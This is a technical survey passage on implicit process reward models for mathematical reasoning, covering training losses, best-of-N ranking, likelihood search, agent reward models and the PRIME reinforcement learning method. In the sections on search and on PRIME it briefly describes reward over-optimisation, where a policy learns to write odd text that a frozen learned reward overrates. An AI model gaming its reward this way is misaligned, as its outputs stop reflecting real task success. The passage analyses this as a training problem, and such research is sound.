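The sum of the first two terms is smallest at $r_\phi^+ = \log 2 = 0.693$. This equals the ceiling for $p = 0.5$ at $\beta = 1$, so the target is attainable. If $\beta = 0.05$ is put in front of the log-ratio and the loss is unchanged, the target is no longer attainable on average, because a reward of 0.693 then requires correct answers to become $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as probable as before. NCA's loss on correct answers still has its minimum at a finite reward, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the reward rises. Chen and colleagues found that NCA, unlike DPO, kept the probability of preferred responses from falling.

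Squared error suits rewards that are not simply right or wrong. *AgentRM* uses it to fit the log-ratio to the fraction of a task that an agent completed, with 16 attempts per task. The fit cannot be exact, because the average of $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$ has to equal 1, but the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ is above 1 if no reward is negative and some are positive.

One could estimate $Z(x)$ from samples and subtract the constant first, but this is difficult on hard problems. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates $Z(x)$ from 24 reference responses per prompt. For 37% of the prompts, at most one of the 24 was correct. The paper's 95% bound on the error in $\log Z(x)$ averaged 2.9 for these prompts, which is a factor of about 18 in $Z(x)$, and 0.15 for prompts where all 24 were correct.

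### How the losses divide credit between tokens

A low loss on whole responses does not guarantee sensible token rewards. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits one number for the finished response, but scoring uses the partial sums.

The A/B example shows how much freedom this leaves. The reference picks each method half the time and succeeds with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. Three reward models at $\beta = 0.05$ could all have learned never to give a wrong answer and differ only in how often they start with A.

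| Chance of starting with A | Reward for A | Reward for B | DPO loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.024 | −0.046 | 0 | 0.3380 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3404 |
| 0.2 | −0.046 | +0.024 | 0 | 0.3485 |

All three models separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so their DPO loss is zero, but the last one rewards the worse method and penalises the better one. With consistent labels, the DPO loss at its minimum does not depend on how a model divides probability among correct answers.

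With unlimited samples from the reference and a fully flexible $\pi_\phi$, cross-entropy does have a unique minimum, which is the reference conditioned on success (the first row). Moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones lowers the loss. Among correct answers, the loss is convex in the ratio of each answer's probability under $\pi_\phi$ to its probability under the reference, so it is lowest when this ratio is $1/p$ for all of them. Each token's reward is then $\beta$ times the change in the log-probability of success, which is the small-$\beta$ limit of the true token reward.

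This is a better theoretical justification for the cross-entropy version than Proposition 3.1, because it concerns the actual labels. But reversing the credit for A and B raises the loss by only about 3%, a difference that noise in a finite training set could easily hide.

DPO can still learn to reward the right token before it reaches the minimum of its loss. In 64% of pairs, the correct answer begins with A and the wrong one with B, so at the start of training these pairs raise the reward for A. Only 4% raise the reward for B, and in the rest both answers begin with the same token. The model therefore starts by learning to reward A, though nothing in the loss stops that reward from growing past the correct value. The usefulness of DPO's token rewards depends on the loss, the course of training, and how the network generalises from one prompt to another.

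### Between the average and the maximum

Yuan and colleagues also argue that their values should be more accurate than step labels from sampled completions. Their Proposition 3.2 states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r_\phi \mid s\right] \le q_\phi(s) \le \max_{y \text{ from } s} r_\phi(x,y).$$

The first inequality is Jensen's inequality again, and the second holds because an average of exponentials cannot exceed the largest of them. The paper identifies the lower bound with soft labels (the fraction of completions that succeed) and the upper bound with hard labels (whether any completion succeeds). According to the paper, soft labels are too low and hard labels too high, so a value in between could avoid both errors.

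The conclusion does not follow. One reason is that the bounds are the average and maximum of the *learned* reward, whereas the labels in *Math-Shepherd* come from checking real final answers. If the model has learned to reward long answers, $q_\phi$ lies between the average and maximum reward for length, and the proposition implies nothing about success.

Lying between two estimates also doesn't make a value closer to the truth than either of them. Suppose the learned reward did match the true one, and compare the exact soft value at $\beta = 0.05$ with the average labels from eight completions:

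| Reference's chance of success from the prefix | Average soft label | Average hard label | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In the first two rows, the soft value overstates the reference model's chance of success at least as much as the hard label does. The overstatement is much worse in the first row, because the hard label's eight samples often miss a rare success that the soft value's exact formula counts. If the soft value is meant to measure the best attainable score under the penalised objective instead, then the hard label's overstatement of the chance of success is not a reason to prefer the soft value.

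According to the proposition, $q_\phi$ also reaches the lower bound as $\beta$ grows and the upper bound as $\beta$ shrinks. This is true if the reward stays fixed while $\beta$ changes, but in an implicit PRM the reward is itself $\beta$ times a log-ratio. For a given pair of models, changing $\beta$ multiplies the learned value and both bounds by the same factor, so the value's relative position between the bounds stays the same. Changing that position requires training a different $\pi_\phi$.

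As empirical support, Yuan and colleagues cite a comparison by Zhang and colleagues in which soft-value labels did slightly better than both soft and hard labels. Zhang and colleagues computed those soft values from sampled completions with checked answers, not from a log-ratio, so the comparison doesn't test whether outcome training recovers them. They tried KL weights from 10 down to about 0.07 and got the best results at 0.5 to 1 on MATH and at 0.07 on the easier GSM8K. Yuan and colleagues used 0.05, which is below that range.

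Learned values could still be better than sampled labels, because a label from eight completions is noisy, while a trained model averages over many thousands of solutions and gives the same prefix the same score every time. A direct test would compare changes in $q_\phi$ with measured changes in the reference model's success rate from the same prefixes. Yuan and colleagues instead tested how well the scores pick out correct answers, and models trained with three of their four losses did better than their own version of *Math-Shepherd*.

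## Ranking answers and guiding search with the step rewards

Most of the evidence about implicit PRMs comes from best-of-N selection, in which the reward model chooses among solutions from a generator model. Good results show that the scores help choose between finished answers, but they are weaker evidence that the scores credit the right steps, because a model could also rank answers well by judging only how they end.

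### Best-of-N on competition mathematics

Yuan and colleagues tested the Llama-3.1-8B reward models from the previous section on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH. Three generators produced the candidate answers, and each answer's score was its lowest step reward. The table gives the percentage of correct picks with 64 candidates, and the average over all three generators with 4, 16 and 64 candidates.

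| Reward model | Mistral-7B, 64 | Llama-3.1-8B, 64 | Llama-3.1-70B, 64 | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single sample) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Implicit PRM, NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| *Math-Shepherd*, reimplemented | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
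| *AutoPSV*, reimplemented | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.7 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 30.2 | 50.6 | 71.2 | 49.1 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 25.2 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 49.1 |

The two RLHFlow models were the best of the six open reward models tested. The reimplemented methods give a fairer comparison because they used the same training problems and solutions as the implicit PRMs. Yuan and colleagues write that all four losses beat their baselines, but KTO's average is below that of *Math-Shepherd* and equal to that of *AutoPSV*. Some of the other differences are small. An accuracy near 50% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and averaging nine tests on the same problems removes only part of it. Cross-entropy's lead of 0.6 points over *Math-Shepherd* could easily be due to chance, while DPO's lead of 2.6 points is more convincing.

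The saving in computation is much clearer. *Math-Shepherd* took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy model, as reported earlier, and 146.5, 49.9 and 40.3 times as much as DPO for three sizes of training set. Using an implicit PRM, however, takes more computation than using an ordinary reward model, because scoring requires two models instead of one. The total GPU time for writing and scoring the candidates was 50% higher when the generator was Mistral-7B, and 10% higher when it was the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

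Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, needs no reward model. In the same tests, the cross-entropy and KTO models did worse than majority voting. Yuan and colleagues combined voting with reward scores by adding up the scores of all responses with the same final answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. This worked better than either method alone, and cross-entropy became the best of the four losses.

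The combination depends on the zero point of the scores. Adding a constant to every score raises each answer's total by that constant once per vote, so a large enough constant turns the method back into majority voting. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ therefore matters here, although it makes no difference when we rank single answers to one prompt. Cross-entropy may do well in the combination because it trains the level of the scores as well as the differences between them, though nobody has tested this explanation.

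More training data generally helped, and adding solutions per problem helped more than adding problems. Even with one solution per problem, the cross-entropy model improved on every generator's single-sample accuracy. DPO did poorly with two solutions per problem because it needs one right and one wrong, and the two were often both right or both wrong. Removing near-duplicate solutions lowered accuracy, and adding general instructions or coding problems didn't consistently help.

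### The lowest step and the total

The theory supports ranking answers by their total log-ratio, rather than by their lowest-scoring step, as is common practice with process reward models. At the exact optimum, an answer's total log-ratio is $R(x,y) - V^*(s_1)$, so ranking by it would never put a wrong answer above a right one.

Ranking answers by their lowest step has no such guarantee. In the A/B example at $\beta = 1$, choosing method B has a step reward of −0.325. This is the lowest step in both a right and a wrong answer by that method, so the two tie. A wrong answer could even rank above a right one if it lost its initial value of 0.620 in ten equal steps of −0.062.

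Taking the lowest *running total* avoids the problem. The running total after any prefix is $V^*(s) - V^*(s_1)$. With 0/1 rewards, $V^*$ is above zero as long as the reference model can still succeed, so the running total of a right answer always stays above $-V^*(s_1)$, the final total of every wrong answer.

The two rules are easy to confuse. Yuan and colleagues define a step's reward as the change caused by that step and describe their rule as taking the lowest step reward. But *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* notes that existing code for implicit PRMs uses the running total to find the first wrong step in a solution. Under either rule, ranking answers by their lowest step might work better than ranking them by their total when the reward model is imperfect, for example if errors in the token rewards add up over a long answer.

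### Later comparisons

The 2024 results did not hold up when another team trained the models differently. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* compares several reward models, all built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Most of them, including the implicit PRM, were trained on the 445,000 solutions in the *Math-Shepherd* dataset. The models were again tested on MATH-500, with 8, 32 and 64 candidates from each of three generators.

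| Method | How it gets its training signal | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LCA, the paper's own method | final answers only | 55.2 |
| SCAN | sampled completions, with noise reduction | 54.2 |
| *Math-Shepherd* | sampled completions | 53.8 |
| PQM | estimated position of the first error | 52.0 |
| Majority voting | none | 50.2 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | final answers only | 49.6 |
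| OmegaPRM | sampled completions in a search tree | 46.1 |

LCA predicts the probability that each prefix contains an error, then combines these probabilities into a prediction for the whole answer, giving more weight to the prefixes most likely to contain one. Its result suggests that final answers alone are enough to train a good ranker, and that the implicit PRM's weakness comes from how it uses them.

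The implicit PRM's results varied widely between generators. With eight candidates from Qwen2.5-7B, it was the most accurate method, at 70.4%. With candidates from Mistral-7B, its accuracy fell from 19.0% to 17.6% as the number of candidates rose from 8 to 64, while *Math-Shepherd*'s rose from 24.6% to 33.2%.

This comparison has limits. The team was testing a competing method, and it used only the cross-entropy loss, which had already done worse than DPO. It took the lowest step score for implicit PRMs but multiplied the step scores for *Math-Shepherd*. The difference in training data may matter most. Yuan and colleagues' reward model learned from solutions written by its own reference model, while this one learned from other models' solutions. As the previous section explained, log-ratios on such text can reflect style as well as correctness.

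The later paper also adds a majority-voting baseline to the earlier results, because it reuses Yuan and colleagues' candidate answers from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Majority voting over the 64 Llama answers is right for 63.2% of problems, compared with 57.0% for the best reward model in the first table. On the Mistral answers, the DPO model does better than voting, with 28.8% against 22.8%. If both teams graded answers the same way, the implicit PRM helped most where correct answers were too rare to win a vote.

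### Adding step labels

If outcome training had already recovered the exact soft values, step labels from the reference model's completions would add nothing. Yuan and colleagues tested whether they did. They took their DPO model and trained it further on the step labels from their version of *Math-Shepherd*. The average over the nine tests went from 50.4% to 50.1%. (The averages printed for this experiment are about one point lower, but do not match the individual results.)

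This null result fits the theory but does not support it strongly. Yuan and colleagues themselves warn that the labels were noisy and that a better training method might have made use of them. Their printed loss also has a problem. For a step with label $l_t$, equal to 1 or −1, and reward $r_t$, it is

$$-\log \sigma\big(l_t \cdot |r_t|\big).$$

Because of the absolute value, this loss pushes the reward of a bad step towards zero, even if that reward is already negative. It pushes the reward of a good step away from zero, so a negative reward becomes more negative. Yuan and colleagues say they meant to raise the rewards of good steps and lower those of bad ones, which would require removing the absolute value. If they ran the formula as printed, the experiment provides little evidence about step labels.

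Human labels combined with outcome labels have done well in a different kind of model. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, used a fifth of the human-labelled solutions in PRM800K and three outcome-labelled solutions for each step-labelled one. For every step, their model estimates the probability that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability that it repairs a broken one. Starting from a valid state, these estimates determine the probability that the solution is valid after each step:

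$$P(\text{valid after}) = P(\text{valid before})\,(1 - \text{break}) + P(\text{broken before})\cdot \text{repair}.$$

An outcome label applies to the last of these probabilities, but it also trains the earlier estimates because the last probability depends on all of them. The step labels determine what the intermediate states mean. In beam search (described below), the model was on average 5.6% better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had beaten other process reward models of its size in best-of-8 tests in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025).

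None of this measures what good step labels would add to an implicit PRM. The advantage of step supervision may also depend on model size. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* found that its 72-billion-parameter process reward model was only slightly better overall than an outcome reward model of the same size. But *The Weakest Link Tells It All* acknowledges that its outcome-trained method, though the best in its own comparison, still lags behind models trained on human step labels.

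### Leaving out the reference model

The log-ratio compares the trainable model with a reference model, but the reference was almost unnecessary for ranking. When Yuan and colleagues trained and scored with the trainable model's log-probability alone, the average was 50.3%, compared with 50.4% for the full method. When they left the reference out only at the scoring stage, the results with 64 candidates changed by about one point at most.

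Ranking answers by the log-probabilities of the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45.8%, slightly better than the KTO model. This achieved about 60% of the DPO model's improvement over a single sample. Much of the ranking ability attributed to the implicit PRM may therefore come from the starting model's preference for typical solutions, which are more often correct.

Yuan and colleagues give a theoretical reason for dropping the reference. Proposition 3.1 also holds for a reference that gives every token the same probability, and they argue that this constant cancels when we compare answers. But the constant appears once per token, so it cancels only between texts of equal length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and $\beta = 0.05$, it adds $0.05 \times \log 100{,}000 = 0.58$ per token, so two extra tokens would outweigh the whole reward difference between a right and a wrong answer.

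In fact, the theory predicts that leaving out the reference should matter. At the exact optimum,

$$\beta \log \pi^*(y \mid x) = R(x,y) - V^*(s_1) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

At $\beta = 0.05$, a difference of 20 in the reference's log-probability has the same effect as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. If the average log-probability per token is −0.25, a right answer that is 80 tokens longer than a wrong one loses all of its advantage. Scoring by the lowest step limits this effect, because a step is much shorter than an answer. Still, it is hard to count a result as evidence that the log-ratio measures soft value when removing the reference barely changes that result.

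### A good ranker that solves fewer problems

When the implicit PRMs solved MATH-500 problems themselves, as the previous section reported, their accuracy fell from 45.2% before training to 28.6% with cross-entropy and 25.8% with DPO. We can connect this fall to the learned rewards exactly. By definition, $\pi_\phi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$. Adding this up over the correct responses gives

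$$\pi_\phi(\text{correct} \mid x) = p(x)\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big) \,\middle|\, \text{correct}\right],$$

where $p(x)$ is the reference's success rate on the problem. The new success rate is the old one multiplied by the average of $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$ over the reference's correct responses.

For the soft-optimal policy, this average is above 1 on every problem that the reference sometimes solves and sometimes fails. So if accuracy falls on even one problem, $\pi_\phi$ is not soft-optimal for correctness. If the reference solved each problem 45.2% of the time, the average would be $25.8/45.2 = 0.57$ for the DPO model, and the average over wrong responses would be $74.2/54.8 = 1.35$. For cross-entropy, the two averages would be 0.63 and 1.30.

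The trained models raised the total probability of wrong answers and lowered that of right ones, yet they were good at picking out right answers. Both can be true because a few responses with enormous ratios can dominate an average of exponentials, as the invented figures below illustrate.

| Kind of response | Probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Ratio $\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Probability under $\pi_\phi$ | Reward at $\beta = 0.05$ |
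|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct | 0.450 | 0.55 | 0.248 | −0.030 |
| Ordinary, wrong | 0.549 | 0.05 | 0.027 | −0.150 |
| Odd text, wrong | 0.001 | 725 | 0.725 | +0.329 |

This model always ranks an ordinary correct answer above an ordinary wrong one, but it solves only 25% of problems. Training can easily lead to such a state, because the DPO loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less probable. The probability they lose must move to other responses, and no label penalises those outside the training data. Cross-entropy rewards high probability for correct responses, but it doesn't determine where the probability taken from wrong ones goes either.

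If this is what happened, ranking should get riskier as the number of candidates grows. In the example, odd text ranks first whenever it appears, which happens 0.4% of the time with 4 samples from the reference and 6% of the time with 64. Some results fit this pattern. With candidates from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the cross-entropy model's accuracy fell from 70.6% with 4 candidates to 67.2% with 64. Other errors in the scores could produce the same fall, and Yuan and colleagues do not examine what their trained models write when they fail.

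The paper also does not give the decoding settings for this test, and the identity holds only for sampling from the model's full distribution. Sampling at a low temperature or using greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) would measure the accuracy of a different policy, and the averages above would change. The main conclusion depends less on these settings, because at $\beta = 0.05$ the exact optimum should solve nearly every problem within the reference's reach under greedy decoding too.

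### Searching by likelihood

A step score can also guide the writing of an answer, by deciding which partial answers to continue. One could train a separate network to estimate the soft value for this purpose. Rafailov and colleagues show that the exact optimum makes this unnecessary. Taking the logarithm of the earlier formula for the probability of a prefix gives

$$\beta \log \pi^*(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid x) = V^*(s_{t+1}) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid x) - V^*(s_1).$$

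The last term is the same for every partial answer to the prompt. (Rafailov and colleagues print it with the opposite sign, which does not affect the ranking.) Searching for the most probable partial answer under $\pi^*$ is therefore the same as searching for the one with the highest soft value plus $\beta$ times its log-probability under the reference. In the A/B example at $\beta = 1$, method A scores $0.865 + \log 0.5 = 0.172$, which equals $0.620 + \log 0.639$, the value at the start plus the optimal policy's log-probability of A.

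Likelihood search differs from ranking by the running total of log-ratio rewards, because that total leaves out the reference's log-probability. It also does not maximise the KL-regularised objective, which requires sampling from $\pi^*$ instead of always taking its most probable response. That response can be wrong. For example, if the reference assigns probability 0.6 to a wrong answer and 0.4 to a right one, likelihood search picks the wrong one whenever $\beta$ is above about 2.5.

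Rafailov and colleagues tested likelihood search with DPO models on the summaries of Reddit posts described earlier. They used *beam search*, which repeatedly extends a fixed number of partial texts and keeps the most probable results. GPT-4 compared the summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries that human judges had preferred. For models trained at three values of $\beta$, the win rate was 10 to 15% higher with five beams than with one. Other researchers had achieved a similar improvement with a separately trained value network.

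With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often, even though GPT-4 is known to rate long answers highly. The extra length is strange for likelihood search, since each added token can only lower the probability of a text. The long summaries probably contained many tokens to which the model gave a probability close to one, as repetitive text does, or the search program may have corrected for length.

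Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimisation, in which a thorough search finds text that the learned reward overrates. An imperfect reward is a likely cause, but the search objective could also contribute, because a policy's most probable text need not be typical of what it writes. They suggest that it may be safer to let another model propose complete answers and use the DPO model only to rank them, as the earlier system V-STaR does. The proposing model rarely writes the odd text that an unrestricted search can reach.

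### Choosing between an agent's attempts

Agents that browse websites or act in simulated houses take many steps and often receive one score at the end, so easy-to-obtain step rewards would be especially useful for them. *AgentRM* compares three ways to choose among five attempts at a task. Its explicit reward model learned step values from a search tree, in which the agent tried many continuations of each partial attempt. Its implicit PRM learned only from the final scores of complete attempts. The third method used an 8-billion-parameter language model as the judge.

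The first column of results below shows the average over nine tasks, six of which the reward models were not trained on, with an ordinary Llama-3-8B model as the agent. The other columns are for an agent first trained on expert examples of three of the tasks: online shopping (Webshop), household chores (Alfworld) and science experiments (Sciworld).

| Method | Nine tasks | Webshop | Alfworld | Sciworld |
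|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 52.7 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Explicit reward model | 61.5 | 71.0 | 94.8 | 76.1 |
| Implicit PRM | 54.7 | 66.4 | 94.8 | 70.6 |
| Language model as judge | 52.1 | 60.5 | 64.9 | 62.3 |

The explicit model gained 8.8 points over a single attempt across the nine tasks, and the implicit PRM gained 2.0. The implicit PRM made results worse on three tasks, including Sciworld, where the ordinary agent's score fell from 48.5 to 35.4 even though the reward model's training included similar science tasks. The same method raised the fine-tuned agent's Sciworld score. The training attempts came from the fine-tuned agent, so the implicit PRM may have been unreliable on attempts in a different style. The explicit model also learned from the fine-tuned agent's attempts, but it still improved the ordinary agent's score slightly, to 50.1.

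The number of candidates also mattered on a set of planning puzzles, where the explicit model kept improving as the agent made more attempts, while the implicit PRM eventually got worse.

The explicit model also had the step values from the search tree, which took far more interaction with the tasks to collect. Part of its advantage may come from that extra information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the log-ratio. A fair test would train an ordinary outcome reward model on the same complete attempts.

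## Using the step rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use the token rewards to train the language model itself, which best-of-N selection leaves unchanged. The policy's outputs change during training, so a fixed reward model gradually goes out of date. Updating an ordinary process reward model would require a constant supply of new step labels, but an implicit PRM can learn from the outcome labels that the training run already produces.

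In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a training method called PRIME on this idea. Some of them had also helped introduce implicit PRMs. The details below follow the September 2025 revision.

### One iteration of PRIME

PRIME starts from a single model. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 worked examples and used copies of the result as the policy $\pi_\theta$, the reward model $\pi_\phi$ and the fixed reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They call this starting point the SFT model, for supervised fine-tuning. Each iteration has seven steps:

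1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks them. A mathematics answer gets $R = 1$ if it matches the known result and 0 otherwise, while a piece of code gets the fraction of tests that it passes.
3. PRIME drops the problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy and keeps those with a success rate between 20% and 80%. For mathematics, this means one, two or three correct answers out of four.
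4. $\pi_\phi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ process the remaining answers, and their log-ratio at $\beta = 0.05$ gives a reward for every token.
5. $\pi_\phi$ trains on the same answers with the cross-entropy loss, using the outcomes from step 2 as labels.
6. PRIME combines the outcome rewards and the token rewards into an advantage for each token.
7. The policy takes gradient steps on these advantages with a clipped loss.

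For step 6, let $K$ be the number of answers to a problem, $R^i$ the outcome reward of answer $i$, and $r^i_u$ the reward of its token $u$. The advantage of token $t$ is

$$A^i_t = \underbrace{R^i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R^j}_{\text{outcome}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{u=t}^{T_i} \gamma^{u-t}\left(r^i_u - b^i\right)}_{\text{token rewards}}.$$

The outcome part compares an answer with the average of the others, which is known as a *leave-one-out* baseline. If one answer in four is correct, it gets $1 - 0 = 1$, and each wrong one gets $0 - 1/3 = -0.33$. In the token part, $b^i$ is the average token reward in the other answers. (The printed formula subtracts their total rewards at every token, but the text describes averages, and the paper's formula for GRPO divides by length.)

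The clipped loss comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The loss multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the answer. Once that ratio is far enough above 1 for a positive advantage, or far enough below 1 for a negative one, the token stops contributing to the gradient.

Cui and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to 0 in all their experiments. They therefore do not train the policy on the KL-regularised objective, and $\pi^*$ is not its target. The derivation supplies only the form of the reward model. They acknowledge this, describing the log-ratio as a way to parameterise a reward rather than as a consequence of an optimal policy.

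The filter in step 3 also limits how much the token rewards can help, because PRIME discards problems where all four answers are wrong. A dense reward could add the most on these problems, since the outcome part of every advantage is zero.

### Results on mathematics and code

After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on five mathematics and two coding benchmarks. The paper reports an average of 36.9% for the same algorithm with outcome rewards alone, but the seven individual results for that baseline average 38.1%, so either the reported average or one of the entries must be a misprint. If the entries are right, the gain is 2.9 points rather than 4.1. PRIME scored higher on six of the benchmarks and tied on AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 problems.

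PRIME reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 40% as many steps, hence the claimed 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency. But training $\pi_\phi$ as well lengthened each step from 531 to 680 seconds by the paper's timings, an increase of 28% (the text gives 24%), so PRIME reached that reward roughly twice as fast.

Cui and colleagues also added the token rewards to three other algorithms. PPO's baseline is a separate network that predicts the reward, and plain REINFORCE has no baseline.

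| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 36.9 (38.1 recalculated) | 41.0 | 4.1 (2.9) |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 | 1.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 | 1.7 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 | 3.6 |

One more correct answer on AIME raises these averages by half a point, so the gains for REINFORCE and GRPO are modest. But all four gains are positive, and PRIME kept its advantage in longer runs. It was 3.7% ahead of outcome rewards over 800 steps, and 4.4% ahead when the policy generated 16 answers to each problem instead of four.

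Using a learned reward takes less computation than VinePPO's method, which estimates the value of a prefix by sampling completions from it. When a 1.1-billion-parameter model was trained on MATH for 96 steps, PRIME and VinePPO reached practically the same accuracy on 500 test problems (18.8% and 18.4%), but PRIME took 1.2 hours and VinePPO took 13.9.

Other researchers have since found a gain of similar size. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) compares several methods trained on PRIME's reinforcement learning data. Its reported differences imply that PRIME beat GRPO by about 2.5% on average over six benchmarks. But PRIME scored a little over 2% below SPRO, which takes token rewards from the policy's own log-ratio and has no separate reward model. The paper's method, P2T, scored highest, 4.7% above PRIME. P2T extracts token credit from an existing process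 reward model trained on step labels, so it depends on the kind of supervision that PRIME was meant to avoid.

Cui and colleagues also tried skipping the fine-tuning stage. Starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME overtook the official instruction-tuned version within 32 steps, and a 32-billion-parameter model did the same within 16. Progress levelled off at around 50 steps, they suggest because the answers had become less diverse. The paper shows no outcome-only run from the same base models, so it is unclear whether the token rewards contributed to these results.

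### Why the reward model has to keep learning

Cui and colleagues found that a reward model that started as a copy of the SFT model led to better results than EurusPRM, which they had trained on 500,000 additional answers from Llama and Qwen models. This was true even when EurusPRM also kept learning during the run. They conjecture that a reward model trained only on the policy's own answers has no mismatch to overcome. This agrees with the evidence from best-of-N selection, where implicit PRMs trained on other models' text were unreliable.

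The frozen EurusPRM was good at telling right answers from wrong ones at first but got worse as the policy changed, while the reward models that kept learning improved. A likely cause of the decline, described in the previous section, is that outcome training can give high rewards to odd text that never appeared in the data. A frozen model goes on rewarding that text, and the policy learns to write it. If the reward model keeps being updated, the verifier marks the text as wrong as soon as the policy produces it, and the next update lowers the text's reward.

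Beyond that, the quality of the reward model mattered little. Reward models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave a 7-billion-parameter policy average scores of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. Training $\pi_\phi$ with DPO gave 32.4%, compared with 32.3% for cross-entropy. Reversing steps 4 and 5, so that $\pi_\phi$ learns the outcomes of a batch before it scores that batch, made its scores more accurate but left the policy's training reward about the same. This is probably because $\pi_\phi$ mostly repeats the outcomes after learning them, and the outcome part of the advantage already contains them.

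### What the token rewards add on average

The log-ratio rewards have a property that makes PRIME much closer to ordinary outcome training than it looks. Take $\gamma = 1$ and leave out $b^i$ for now. The rewards from token $t$ onwards are all the rewards in the answer minus those before $t$:

$$\sum_{u=t}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_u \mid s_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_u \mid s_u)} = r_\phi(x,y) - q_\phi(s_t).$$

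Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the learned reward of the whole answer and $q_\phi(s_t)$ is the learned value of the prefix. The policy gradient multiplies this sum by $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ and averages over the policy's own samples. Since $q_\phi(s_t)$ does not depend on which token comes next, its contribution to the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[q_\phi(s_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = q_\phi(s_t)\, \nabla \sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) = q_\phi(s_t)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

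A term with this property is a *baseline*. It can make the gradient less noisy, but it cannot change the gradient's expected direction. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r_\phi(x,y) - q_\phi(s_t)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big].$$

We would get exactly the same gradient by treating $\pi_\phi$ as an outcome reward model and giving its whole reward at the last token. Dividing that reward among the tokens affects only the noise in the gradient estimate.

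Reducing noise can still help. In the A/B example at $\beta = 1$, suppose the policy still equals the reference and the rewards are exact. Without the prefix term, the second token's gradient is multiplied by the total reward, +0.380 or −0.620, which has a mean square of 0.264. Subtracting the learned value of the first token lowers the mean square to 0.167, and no baseline that depends only on the first token could lower it below 0.160. On real answers, the reduction depends on how well $q_\phi$ predicts the final reward from a partial answer. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* pointed out that outcome training never fits the partial sums directly.

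If the learned reward were exact, so that $r_\phi(x,y) = R(x,y) - c(x)$, adding it to the outcome reward would double the expected gradient. This would have little effect, because AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, largely cancels out the overall scale of the gradient. So any benefit must come from lower noise or from differences between $r_\phi$ and $R$. Such differences might help if, for example, a right answer reached by a lucky guess received a lower learned reward than one with sound working, but they could equally well reflect length or style.

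PRIME's token rewards change the outcome reward. Cui and colleagues describe them as potential-based shaping with $q_\phi$ as the potential, and conclude that they leave the optimal policy unchanged. That guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires every finished answer to the same problem to have the same potential, and in PRIME that potential is $r_\phi(x,y)$, which varies between answers. The verified outcome limits the effect, since a wrong answer can score higher than a right one only if its learned reward is higher by more than 1.

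The missing KL penalty matters here too. Applying the earlier formula for the average log-ratio to whole answers gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi).$$

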